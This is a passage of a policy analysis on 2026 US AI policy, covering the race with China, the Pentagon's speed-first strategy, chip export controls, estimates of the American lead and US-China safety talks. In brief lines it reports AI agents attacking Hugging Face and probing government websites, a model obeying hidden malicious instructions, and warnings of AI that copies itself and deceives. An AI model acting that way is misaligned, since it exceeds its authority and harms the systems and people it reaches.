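Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sits on the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," he told Axios in an interview published on 3 October. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also warned that Chinese models can be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but come without guardrails. That is a safety reason to want American models to dominate, because fewer people would then rely on models with weak safeguards. But if Bessent's figures are right, staying ahead would not remove the nearly equivalent models without guardrails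 that already exist.

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if development became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

### Speed at the Department of War

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has turned the preference for speed into orders. In the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026, he told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), does not define how imperfect a model's alignment may be. Its instructions include the following:

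- The newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and the department should treat this as a main criterion when it buys AI.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the processes that can get in the way.
- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

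Hegseth promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Hegseth has a reasonable case for accepting imperfect alignment. A commander with last year's planning tools may lose soldiers to an enemy with better ones, and no current model is perfectly aligned. Armies have often fielded flawed weapons because the alternative was worse. But the strategy decides in advance, for every use, that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A model that drafts travel forms can make mistakes without doing much harm. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, however, covers AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps by which a military finds and attacks a target. Hegseth could have accepted imperfect alignment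 for travel forms and demanded much more for targeting.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how quickly it adopts AI while ignoring reliability. This is slightly unfair, since the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the monthly reports on the seven leading projects are to focus on how fast teams deploy and update their systems. Hegseth did not ask for a count of how often the systems act outside their instructions, so he could receive good reports for a year while such cases became more common.

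The policy now affects a lot of everyday work. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's own strategy makes the same trade-off. It also reports that the department's main generative AI platform grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day in June 2026, about half of the department's three million staff.

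Trump has since accepted one limit, at least verbally. Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supports the principle but told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Orders to put speed first make it more likely that officers will take part in decisions with little control over them, as when an officer approves a target every ten seconds.

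### Doubts about the danger and about the companies

Vance has become the administration's main sceptic about the AI companies' motives. When the heads of several of these companies called for government oversight in September 2026, he compared their request to a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (Arvinte, 2026) summarises the interview in which he gave his reasons to the New York Post on 14 September. Vance feared that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from antitrust law and let them behave like a cartel. He saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and he was much more concerned about the steady loss of privacy than about killer robots.

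His suspicion is plausible. A licence that costs $50 million a year to maintain would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would put most start-ups out of business. An agreement among the largest developers to release models less often could also let them charge more for the ones they already have. But Congress could avoid both problems by exempting small developers from mandatory testing and requiring incident reports without giving anyone an antitrust exemption. A self-interested company can also be right about a danger. Vance partly allowed for this when he told the Post that the administration was willing to work with companies to reduce risks.

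David Sacks told Fox News that the warnings from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, were part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting onerous regulation, Sanger and Volz report. The warnings could be accurate even if they were coordinated, and OpenAI had already confirmed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

"This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," Bessent told Axios. People had already proposed solutions, though Bessent may think they are bad ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay with three proposals three weeks earlier, and bills on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns had been before Congress since the summer.

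When Axios asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Combined with Vance's objection to cartels, this leaves each company to slow down alone. American antitrust law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers to the others. Bessent's reply is also hard to reconcile with his determination to keep the lead, which would shrink as much if every American company took his advice as if a law slowed them down. He may only have been challenging the executives to show that they meant what they said.

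By December, Vance was asking Congress for legislation on a different AI problem. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, he said superintelligence "will be just fine" and would make people more prosperous, as long as they control the robots. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports that he urged both parties to protect free speech from AI by law. He also warned that AI could produce extreme inequality and leave Americans with little economic freedom in their own country, according to CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026). So Vance is willing to regulate AI where he sees a harm already under way. His reassurance about superintelligence depends on people keeping control. The researchers he disagrees with doubt that they will, and he did not explain how the government would ensure it.

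### Officials who want both

Other officials reject the idea that the country has to choose. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September that the administration was trying to balance innovation and "running at speed" with securing systems and handling AI responsibly. Sanger and Volz report that by responsible handling he meant keeping the technology away from adversaries. That would cover theft and some kinds of misuse, but not an AI system that escapes its American developer without an adversary's help. Cairncross did not mention the summer's rogue agents.

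Clayton, who compared AI with aviation, told CNBC that the Securities and Exchange Commission had struck a similar balance when he ran it, by helping companies raise money while protecting investors. Aviation and finance did grow under supervision, which counts against Johnson's fear that rules would make the United States lose the AI race. But the commission and the aviation regulator have legal powers that nobody has over AI. For example, a company generally cannot sell shares to the American public until it has registered them and disclosed its finances.

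There is also a historical reason to keep the two jobs apart. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. The Super Intelligence Force has the same double role, since it is supposed to keep America in the lead and review the risks.

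Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and within weeks the administration imposed new controls on chip sales to China. Sullivan also worked on the first substantive joint statement by American and Chinese leaders about the security risks of AI, in which Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, he expects the race for military and commercial AI to intensify, and treats that as a reason for the two governments to take the risks more seriously.

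Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told Sanger and Volz he had no doubt that the technology would keep improving very quickly, "raising urgent questions about biological risks and loss of control". He thought it was no longer possible for the world to act too early.

Sullivan and Buchanan tried this combined approach in office. Their administration restricted chip sales to China and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests, and American companies still led when its term ended. The reporting rules were light and lasted little more than a year. They show that a government can ask for information without giving up the lead, but they are weak evidence of what more it could demand.

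### Putting caution first

Some legislators want to act even at the risk of falling behind. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, responded that Congress's top priority must be to rein in AI companies, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Congress could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also called for attention to the risk that AI could escape human control. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

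Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, shares some of their concerns but is also one of the Senate's harshest critics of China. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research between the United States and China. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. Hawley's record shows that a senator can fear a Chinese lead and still want binding rules at home.

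Ansari's proposed pause would bind only American companies, leaving Chinese ones free to continue. She could argue that a loss of control in America would be a disaster whatever China did, but she would still need to say how long the pause should last and what would happen if Chinese developers caught up during it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter signed by AI company employees, asked for the development of tools to pace AI, without committing anyone to use them. Sanger and Volz describe the letter as a call for the industry to slow down and the government to step in, which is more than it requested. Even Clayton could support the request, since a government that expects to face unknown risks would want the option of using such tools.

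Sanger and Volz also say the letter deliberately echoes Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The comparison is awkward for the signatories because Einstein warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urged the government to speed up American research, which is much closer to what Trump says about China.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it within days. But CBS News also quotes Amodei as arguing that the United States and its partners should keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development.

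Amodei and Clayton therefore agree that a lead makes the country safer, but disagree about what to do with it. If American developers are twelve months ahead, Amodei would use some of those months to test models and improve the means of controlling them. Clayton wants to stay in front, and has not said that he would ever give up any of the lead for extra time. A lead that isn't used this way still has military value and lets defenders see new dangers first, but it doesn't give safety researchers more time between models.

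There are two difficulties with Amodei's plan. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so officials have some reason to discount his advice. And China is unlikely to cooperate with a plan to keep it behind. Many Chinese readers thought the essay was a trick to slow their country down while America ran ahead, according to Kelly and Feng, in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*

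### The leadership argument, premise by premise

Taken together, the officials who put leadership first rely on four premises.

1. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
2. The United States would then lose its lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of moving fast.
4. Being first makes the remaining risks manageable.

The first premise is a prediction about the Chinese government and Chinese companies. According to Kelly and Feng, people around Trump argue that China might promise restraint, break its promise and use the time to overtake the United States. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on 19 November for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Both his speech and the suspicion of officials who have not tried to negotiate a verifiable limit are weak evidence of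 what China would do.

The second is also factual, and the answer depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If Trump is right that the lead is about a year, a two-week pause would use up about 4% of it, while a pause of a year or more could use up all of it. Johnson and Trump tend to speak as if any slowdown would lose the race.

The third premise contains the main value judgement, which is how bad a Chinese government's use of the most powerful AI would be compared with a disaster that kills millions of people, or everyone. What that government would do with the AI is a factual question, though a hard one. Suppose an official believes that a six-month slowdown would lower the chance of a permanent loss of control from 2% to 1% and raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 20%. The official should support the slowdown only if losing control would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese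 lead. Two officials could accept all four of these invented percentages and still disagree about the slowdown if only one of them thinks life under Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction.

The fourth premise is another factual claim, and officials have done the least to defend it. Clayton says being first will help the government address the risks, but he has not explained how it would help with a system that its developer cannot control. The premise is most plausible for cyberattacks, because developers can use the same model to find and fix flaws.

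Even if all four premises are true, they are reasons only against slowing down. They don't rule out securing model weights, reporting incidents or testing models during development, as long as these measures cause little delay. Johnson warned about the race to oppose rushed regulation in general, so he also needs to show that rules cause long delays. Kelly and Feng offer China as a counterexample, because its companies have nearly caught up with American ones under strict domestic controls. But the strictest controls concern what the public may see, so they are poor evidence of how limits on training would affect progress.

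### What probability, and at what price

No administration official gives a probability of catastrophe in these statements, although Trump estimates the American lead in the AI race at a year and Bessent estimates how powerful Chinese models are. Hegseth ranked two risks without estimating the size of either. When Trump says he has no concerns about extinction, he implies that the risk is too small to matter, but he has not said whether a 1% or 10% chance would change his mind.

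None of the officials has said how many months of the American lead, or how much investment, they would give up for a safer model. Legislators who put caution first are just as vague. Sanders relies on another person's estimate of the risk, and Ansari has not said how much of that lead, or how much medical progress, she would give up for a pause.

Trump's decisions on chips give a rough idea of his priorities. He has allowed American companies to sell some advanced AI chips to China under licence, even though Chinese developers can use them to catch up. Kelly and Feng attribute this to his wish for more American sales abroad. Supporters think the sales keep China dependent on American technology, so Trump may not believe he is giving anything up. But if the sales help Chinese developers catch up, he has accepted a smaller American lead for commercial reasons while refusing to accept one for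 safety.

### Who influences the president

The president's opinion largely determines how far his officials will go on AI safety. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration want to do more but do not want to cross Trump. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who was associate chief of policy at CISA until June 2026. He described technology executives calling Trump to complain about a possible policy, and officials then changing or dropping it.

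Garcia was the only former official whom Sanger and Volz quoted by name on this, and he did not identify the policies or the executives. The White House declined to make its main AI policymakers available for questions. Still, Garcia's account fits Trump's decision to call off the first signing of the June order because he didn't want to slow innovation. Detection could suffer seriously, because staff who see a danger have less reason to write a memo warning the president if they expect him to reject any response.

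Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Sacks, two of Trump's closest advisers on AI, have been among the strongest opponents of slowing its development. Huang has flown with Trump to Beijing, and Sacks still advises him from outside government. Both have financial interests in AI. Trump also has a political reason to listen to them. According to Kelly and Feng, companies will invest about $1 trillion in data centres this fiscal year, and that spending is helping to support an economy under pressure from inflation and the war in Iran. A president who cares about growth would hesitate to slow the industry even without lobbying from executives.

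Huang is among those encouraging Trump to go faster, but he rejects the view of China that Trump uses to justify doing so. In April he said it was essential for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other, CBS News reports, and he blamed the lack of contact on "our current attitude about China as an adversary". His company, Nvidia, would like to sell chips in both countries.

The technology industry is also divided. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that development of the most advanced models should slow down, but Trump rejected their advice, even though Musk is close to him. This suggests that Trump listens most to executives who already agree with him, which is a narrower kind of influence than control by the whole industry. Officials could make executives' influence easier to judge by publishing their objections to a proposed safety measure with the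 final decision.

### From the spring to December

Trump's language became more cautious over the autumn. His opposition to binding rules changed much less.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Binding rules on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump discusses "guardrails" for AI with Xi in Beijing | None proposed |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on pre-release reviews | The order does not authorise compulsory licensing |
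| 10–14 September | Trump says he has no concerns about extinction, then calls the warnings a "sick conspiracy" | Trump rejects them |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the accord | None, though the accord's text mentions possible laws |
| 9 October | The Super Intelligence Force tells companies that disclosing incidents is "not optional" | No statute behind the demand |
| 19 November | Trump says officials must be "very careful" with AI's "bad elements" | Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI |
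| 3 December | The Force and the companies agree on dates for internal controls and auditors | None; the accord remains voluntary |

The largest change came at the end of September, when Trump endorsed outside audits and said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, two weeks after dismissing the warnings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. Officials were still relying on promises when they met the companies on 3 December.

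Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump, in his November speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Ten weeks earlier, he had said he had no concerns about extinction. The two statements are compatible, since he may have meant fraud or hacking when he spoke of bad elements.

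Several things could explain the new tone. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed government websites, many voters were thinking about AI in the midterms, and Trump gave the November speech in China, whose leader was asking for cooperation on safety. The accord came five weeks before the election, so the result couldn't have prompted it, though fear of the result might have. Trump took all these steps without Congress and could reverse any of them the same way.

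## How large the American lead is, and whether China would accept limits

Officials who warn that a slowdown would let China take over are claiming that the American lead is too small for the United States to slow down for safety, and that China would not slow down as well. Evidence can partly settle both claims. Published estimates of the lead range from about three months to a year. China has rejected calls to slow down, but it has agreed to talk about AI accidents.

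### What the United States leads in

The American lead in AI usually refers to the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The United States is ahead by that measure. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that every model to top its index of AI capabilities since 2023 had been American.

The lead in chips and computing power is probably larger. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on big computing clusters, about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States and about 15% was in China, though the data covered only a small part of the world's total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

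China may be ahead in adopting automation. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Many of those robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures mainly show how quickly Chinese industry automates. But the government wants AI to spread just as fast, and in August 2025 it set a target of 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

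Military use is the hardest to compare because both countries keep most of it secret. The Pentagon has published how many of its staff use its AI platform, but that number does not show whether American forces would fight better than Chinese forces.

Whether a lead in models or in chips matters more depends on the danger. A country needs the best model to find software flaws before its rivals do, and enough chips if it wants to run a million copies of that model. Trump estimated that the United States had a one-year lead but did not specify which kind he meant.

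### How many months ahead

Researchers usually measure the lag between American and Chinese models by finding when an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. If a Chinese model released in September matches an American one from February, the lag is seven months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 months | China with the United States | Trump's remark in September 2026, with no method given |
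| 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI, January 2026, from an index that combines many tests |
| About 3 months on average | The best open-weight models with the best models of any kind | Epoch AI, October 2025, from the same index |
| 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks | UK AI Security Institute |

The two Epoch AI figures differ partly because some leading open models have been American, including several from Meta. The lag of open models is therefore an imperfect measure of China's position, but a better guide to when anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous skill.

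A claim by the Chinese company Z.AI fits the British range. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) says that Beijing was alarmed by the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, about four months after Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted partners, Z.AI announced that it had matched that skill. A company's own announcement should not be relied on too much, but American utilities would be unwise to plan on having much more than four months to repair their systems.

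CAISI's September 2025 evaluation measured the gap in test scores rather than months. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Those results are more than a year old, and the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so the public has to judge the administration's main argument against slowing down without recent government measurements.

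All these estimates may be too low, for two reasons. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use. American companies also keep some of their strongest models private for months, so their lead may be longer than public releases show. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Journal that their laboratories trail American ones by months or more, which fits nearly every row of the table.

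### How long the United States could slow down

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones and keep improving at their present pace. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in seven months. If the Americans continued at half the Chinese pace, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in 14 months. In general, a lag of *L* months closes in *L* / (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the American pace as a share of the Chinese one.

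| Lag today | Months until China draws level if American work stops | At half speed | At 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 35 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 |

Even if China were four months behind, American developers could work a fifth more slowly for well over a year before it caught up. Officials would probably want to keep some of the lead. If the lead were seven months, developers could work at half speed for eight months and still be three months ahead.

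The formula assumes that China's pace would not change, which may be wrong. Chinese developers learn from American products and research, and repeating a proven method is easier than finding a new one, so they might slow down if American companies released less. But investors and engineers might move to Chinese companies if American ones stood still. The table also leaves out theft. A spy who copied the weights of the best American model would eliminate the model lead in a day, although China would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

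### Chips, smuggling and copying

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when his administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. That chip is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell line, and Bessent says it is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia and training models there over the internet. The Institute for Progress estimated that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power at the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

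If American officials closed both routes, China would lose about 40% of that computing power. If its supply were doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about nine months. That is a substantial delay compared with a seven-month lag, but the actual delay would be shorter because enforcement is never complete.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against the rentals. It requires licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption spares American cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but it also makes the rule depend on how well those companies check who is renting from them.

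Distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, is harder for export officials to stop. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match, so counting each account's exchanges would not reveal the fraud. Anthropic wants tighter controls on China and has an interest in describing the threat as serious. But if its count is roughly right, some of the research American developers pay for is also helping to train their competitors' models.

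### The argument over selling chips

Emily Feng, NPR's White House correspondent, told Kelly that trying to beat China while selling it the hardware to catch up was "a big tension in your AI policy".

On 20 November, Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips, and would accept selling it none. But he also said, "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On this view, sales keep Chinese developers tied to American hardware and the profits pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, while a ban would protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also favoured sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

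Bessent's own remarks weaken this argument. If Chinese chips are many years behind, China can't soon replace what America refuses to sell, and each H200 gives Chinese developers something they could not get at home. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips. If so, the offer has so far done little to keep China dependent and little harm, but Chinese companies could start ordering in large numbers whenever their own chips fall short.

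Trump's limit on the chips China can buy also moves as newer chips come out. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that he suggested China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. This delay would keep China a generation behind in the chips it buys, but it would not cap China's total computing power, because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them and paying for the extra electricity.

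### The dispute over Nvidia

On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and that the directors did so within 11 days.

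China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The records that came out during the Huang scandal matter for the American lead because they show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. At 10^15 operations a second each, all 880,000 chips together could reach Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. No single company could have done this, because buyers would have spread the chips across many sites. None of the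 chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Enforcement also looked weak. The Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

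Trump's lobbying for Huang helped bring back one of the strongest advocates of chip sales to China. In the same week, however, his administration's new rule on rented computing took effect, so its policy was loosening in some ways and tightening in others. Congress may settle the matter. Lawmakers want to attach several bills to the annual defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

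Beijing said the November rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options". American officials can therefore tighten chip controls without immediately losing China's cooperation elsewhere, though they can't be sure how far they can go.

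### What China says about the danger

Chinese officials have described loss of control more plainly than most American officials have. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, which it updates every year, China's cyberspace regulator warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". It wrote that an AI might then obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to the Journal, the 2026 edition, published on 14 September, adds that AI is increasingly able to act on people's behalf, affect the physical world and deceive.

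President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, CBS News reports, and said in July that AI should always remain under human control. He repeated the point at the White House in September and when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

None of this has led China to slow down. In the July speech, Xi also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, a reference to American chip controls. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as a way for the United States to assert its technological dominance.

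China's leaders could fear AI and still refuse a general slowdown, because it would keep them in second place. Feng points out that building a model that could turn on humanity is arguably not in China's interest. But the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, lists threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers of AI, alongside threats to infrastructure and the military. When Xi talks about human control, he may partly mean control by the Party. Unless an agreement defined "control", each government could claim to comply while doing different things.

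### Whether Chinese developers want the same systems

In July Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend two years on what he called the "Touch High Project", which includes building AI systems that can improve themselves. This plan is evidence against some Americans' hope that China cares mainly about useful applications and will not race towards self-improving AI. Z.AI and other Chinese companies have also said they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, which they describe as systems that think as people do.

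Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety research, including work on how AI makes decisions. That would be a serious commitment if he keeps it, but he is one executive. His plan doesn't prove that the Chinese state has a similar programme or that Z.AI has enough chips to carry it out.

Many of his peers are less worried. Some engineers at China's leading laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers may become more cautious as they catch up, but only after building equally dangerous systems.

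If Beijing decided to limit AI, it would find the limits easier to impose than Washington would. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules are mostly about political content, but officials could extend the same process to dangerous capabilities. Whether they would do so depends on what the United States offered in return. Beijing has little reason to accept a deal that preserves the American lead. It might consider a common ceiling for both countries, but Trump would then be agreeing to let China catch up.

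### Talks between the two governments

In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on than most AI limits would be, because neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war or had to give up a system he was known to want. The statement also set up no inspections.

The Trump administration has moved in small steps. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue in September 2026. At the Washington summit that followed, the two countries agreed to continue it and set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was "in November 2026".

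Trump seemed reluctant. Before the summit he posted that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Stan reports that Trump said soon afterwards he did not want an AI safety deal with China. On 3 October, Axios reported that his administration would still propose a system for warning China of serious incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spread. By 10 November, Bessent also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing models before release.

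After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced on 20 November that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. The same day, Bessent described an understanding on the use of AI in major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

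The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no announced result had been found by 4 December.

### What an incident channel would need

If an American company's AI agents broke into the control system of a Chinese power station during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either side would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A phone line between the two governments would give them a way to start offering that assurance.

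But Washington can only share what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could have truthfully said during those nine days that they knew nothing about it, and Beijing might not have believed them. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. No statute yet backs the American demand for such reports.

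The two governments would then have to agree on what to report. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the trigger to be more serious, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but could produce dozens of reports a year, each of which might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness. It might be better for engineers to exchange routine reports and for senior officials to call each other about the few incidents that could cause a crisis.

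玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a similar suggestion in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the November talks define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens when a country fails to report one. That goes further than anything the White House has announced.

A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel staffed by technical specialists might stay open more easily during such a dispute, because the specialists could share a list of compromised computers without discussing who was to blame.

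### Verifying a limit on training

A warning system can be useful even if neither side fully trusts the other. A limit on training is riskier, since a country that obeyed it while its rival cheated could lose its lead without knowing. Suppose both countries agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing. Inspectors would have to do four things:

1. Count each country's advanced chips and find out where they are.
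2. Make sure that nobody has built a large data centre in secret.
3. Tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.
4. Do all this without learning trade or military secrets.

Satellites help with the second task, because the largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts and need enormous cooling systems. Smaller ones are easier to hide. A cluster of 10,000 chips might draw about 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses, and it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of enforcing a high limit than a low one.

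The third task is the hardest. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's factories and could examine the missiles leaving them. A data centre that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and an inspector would repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the records. The scheme depends on every large cluster using chips with this feature, including those made in China.

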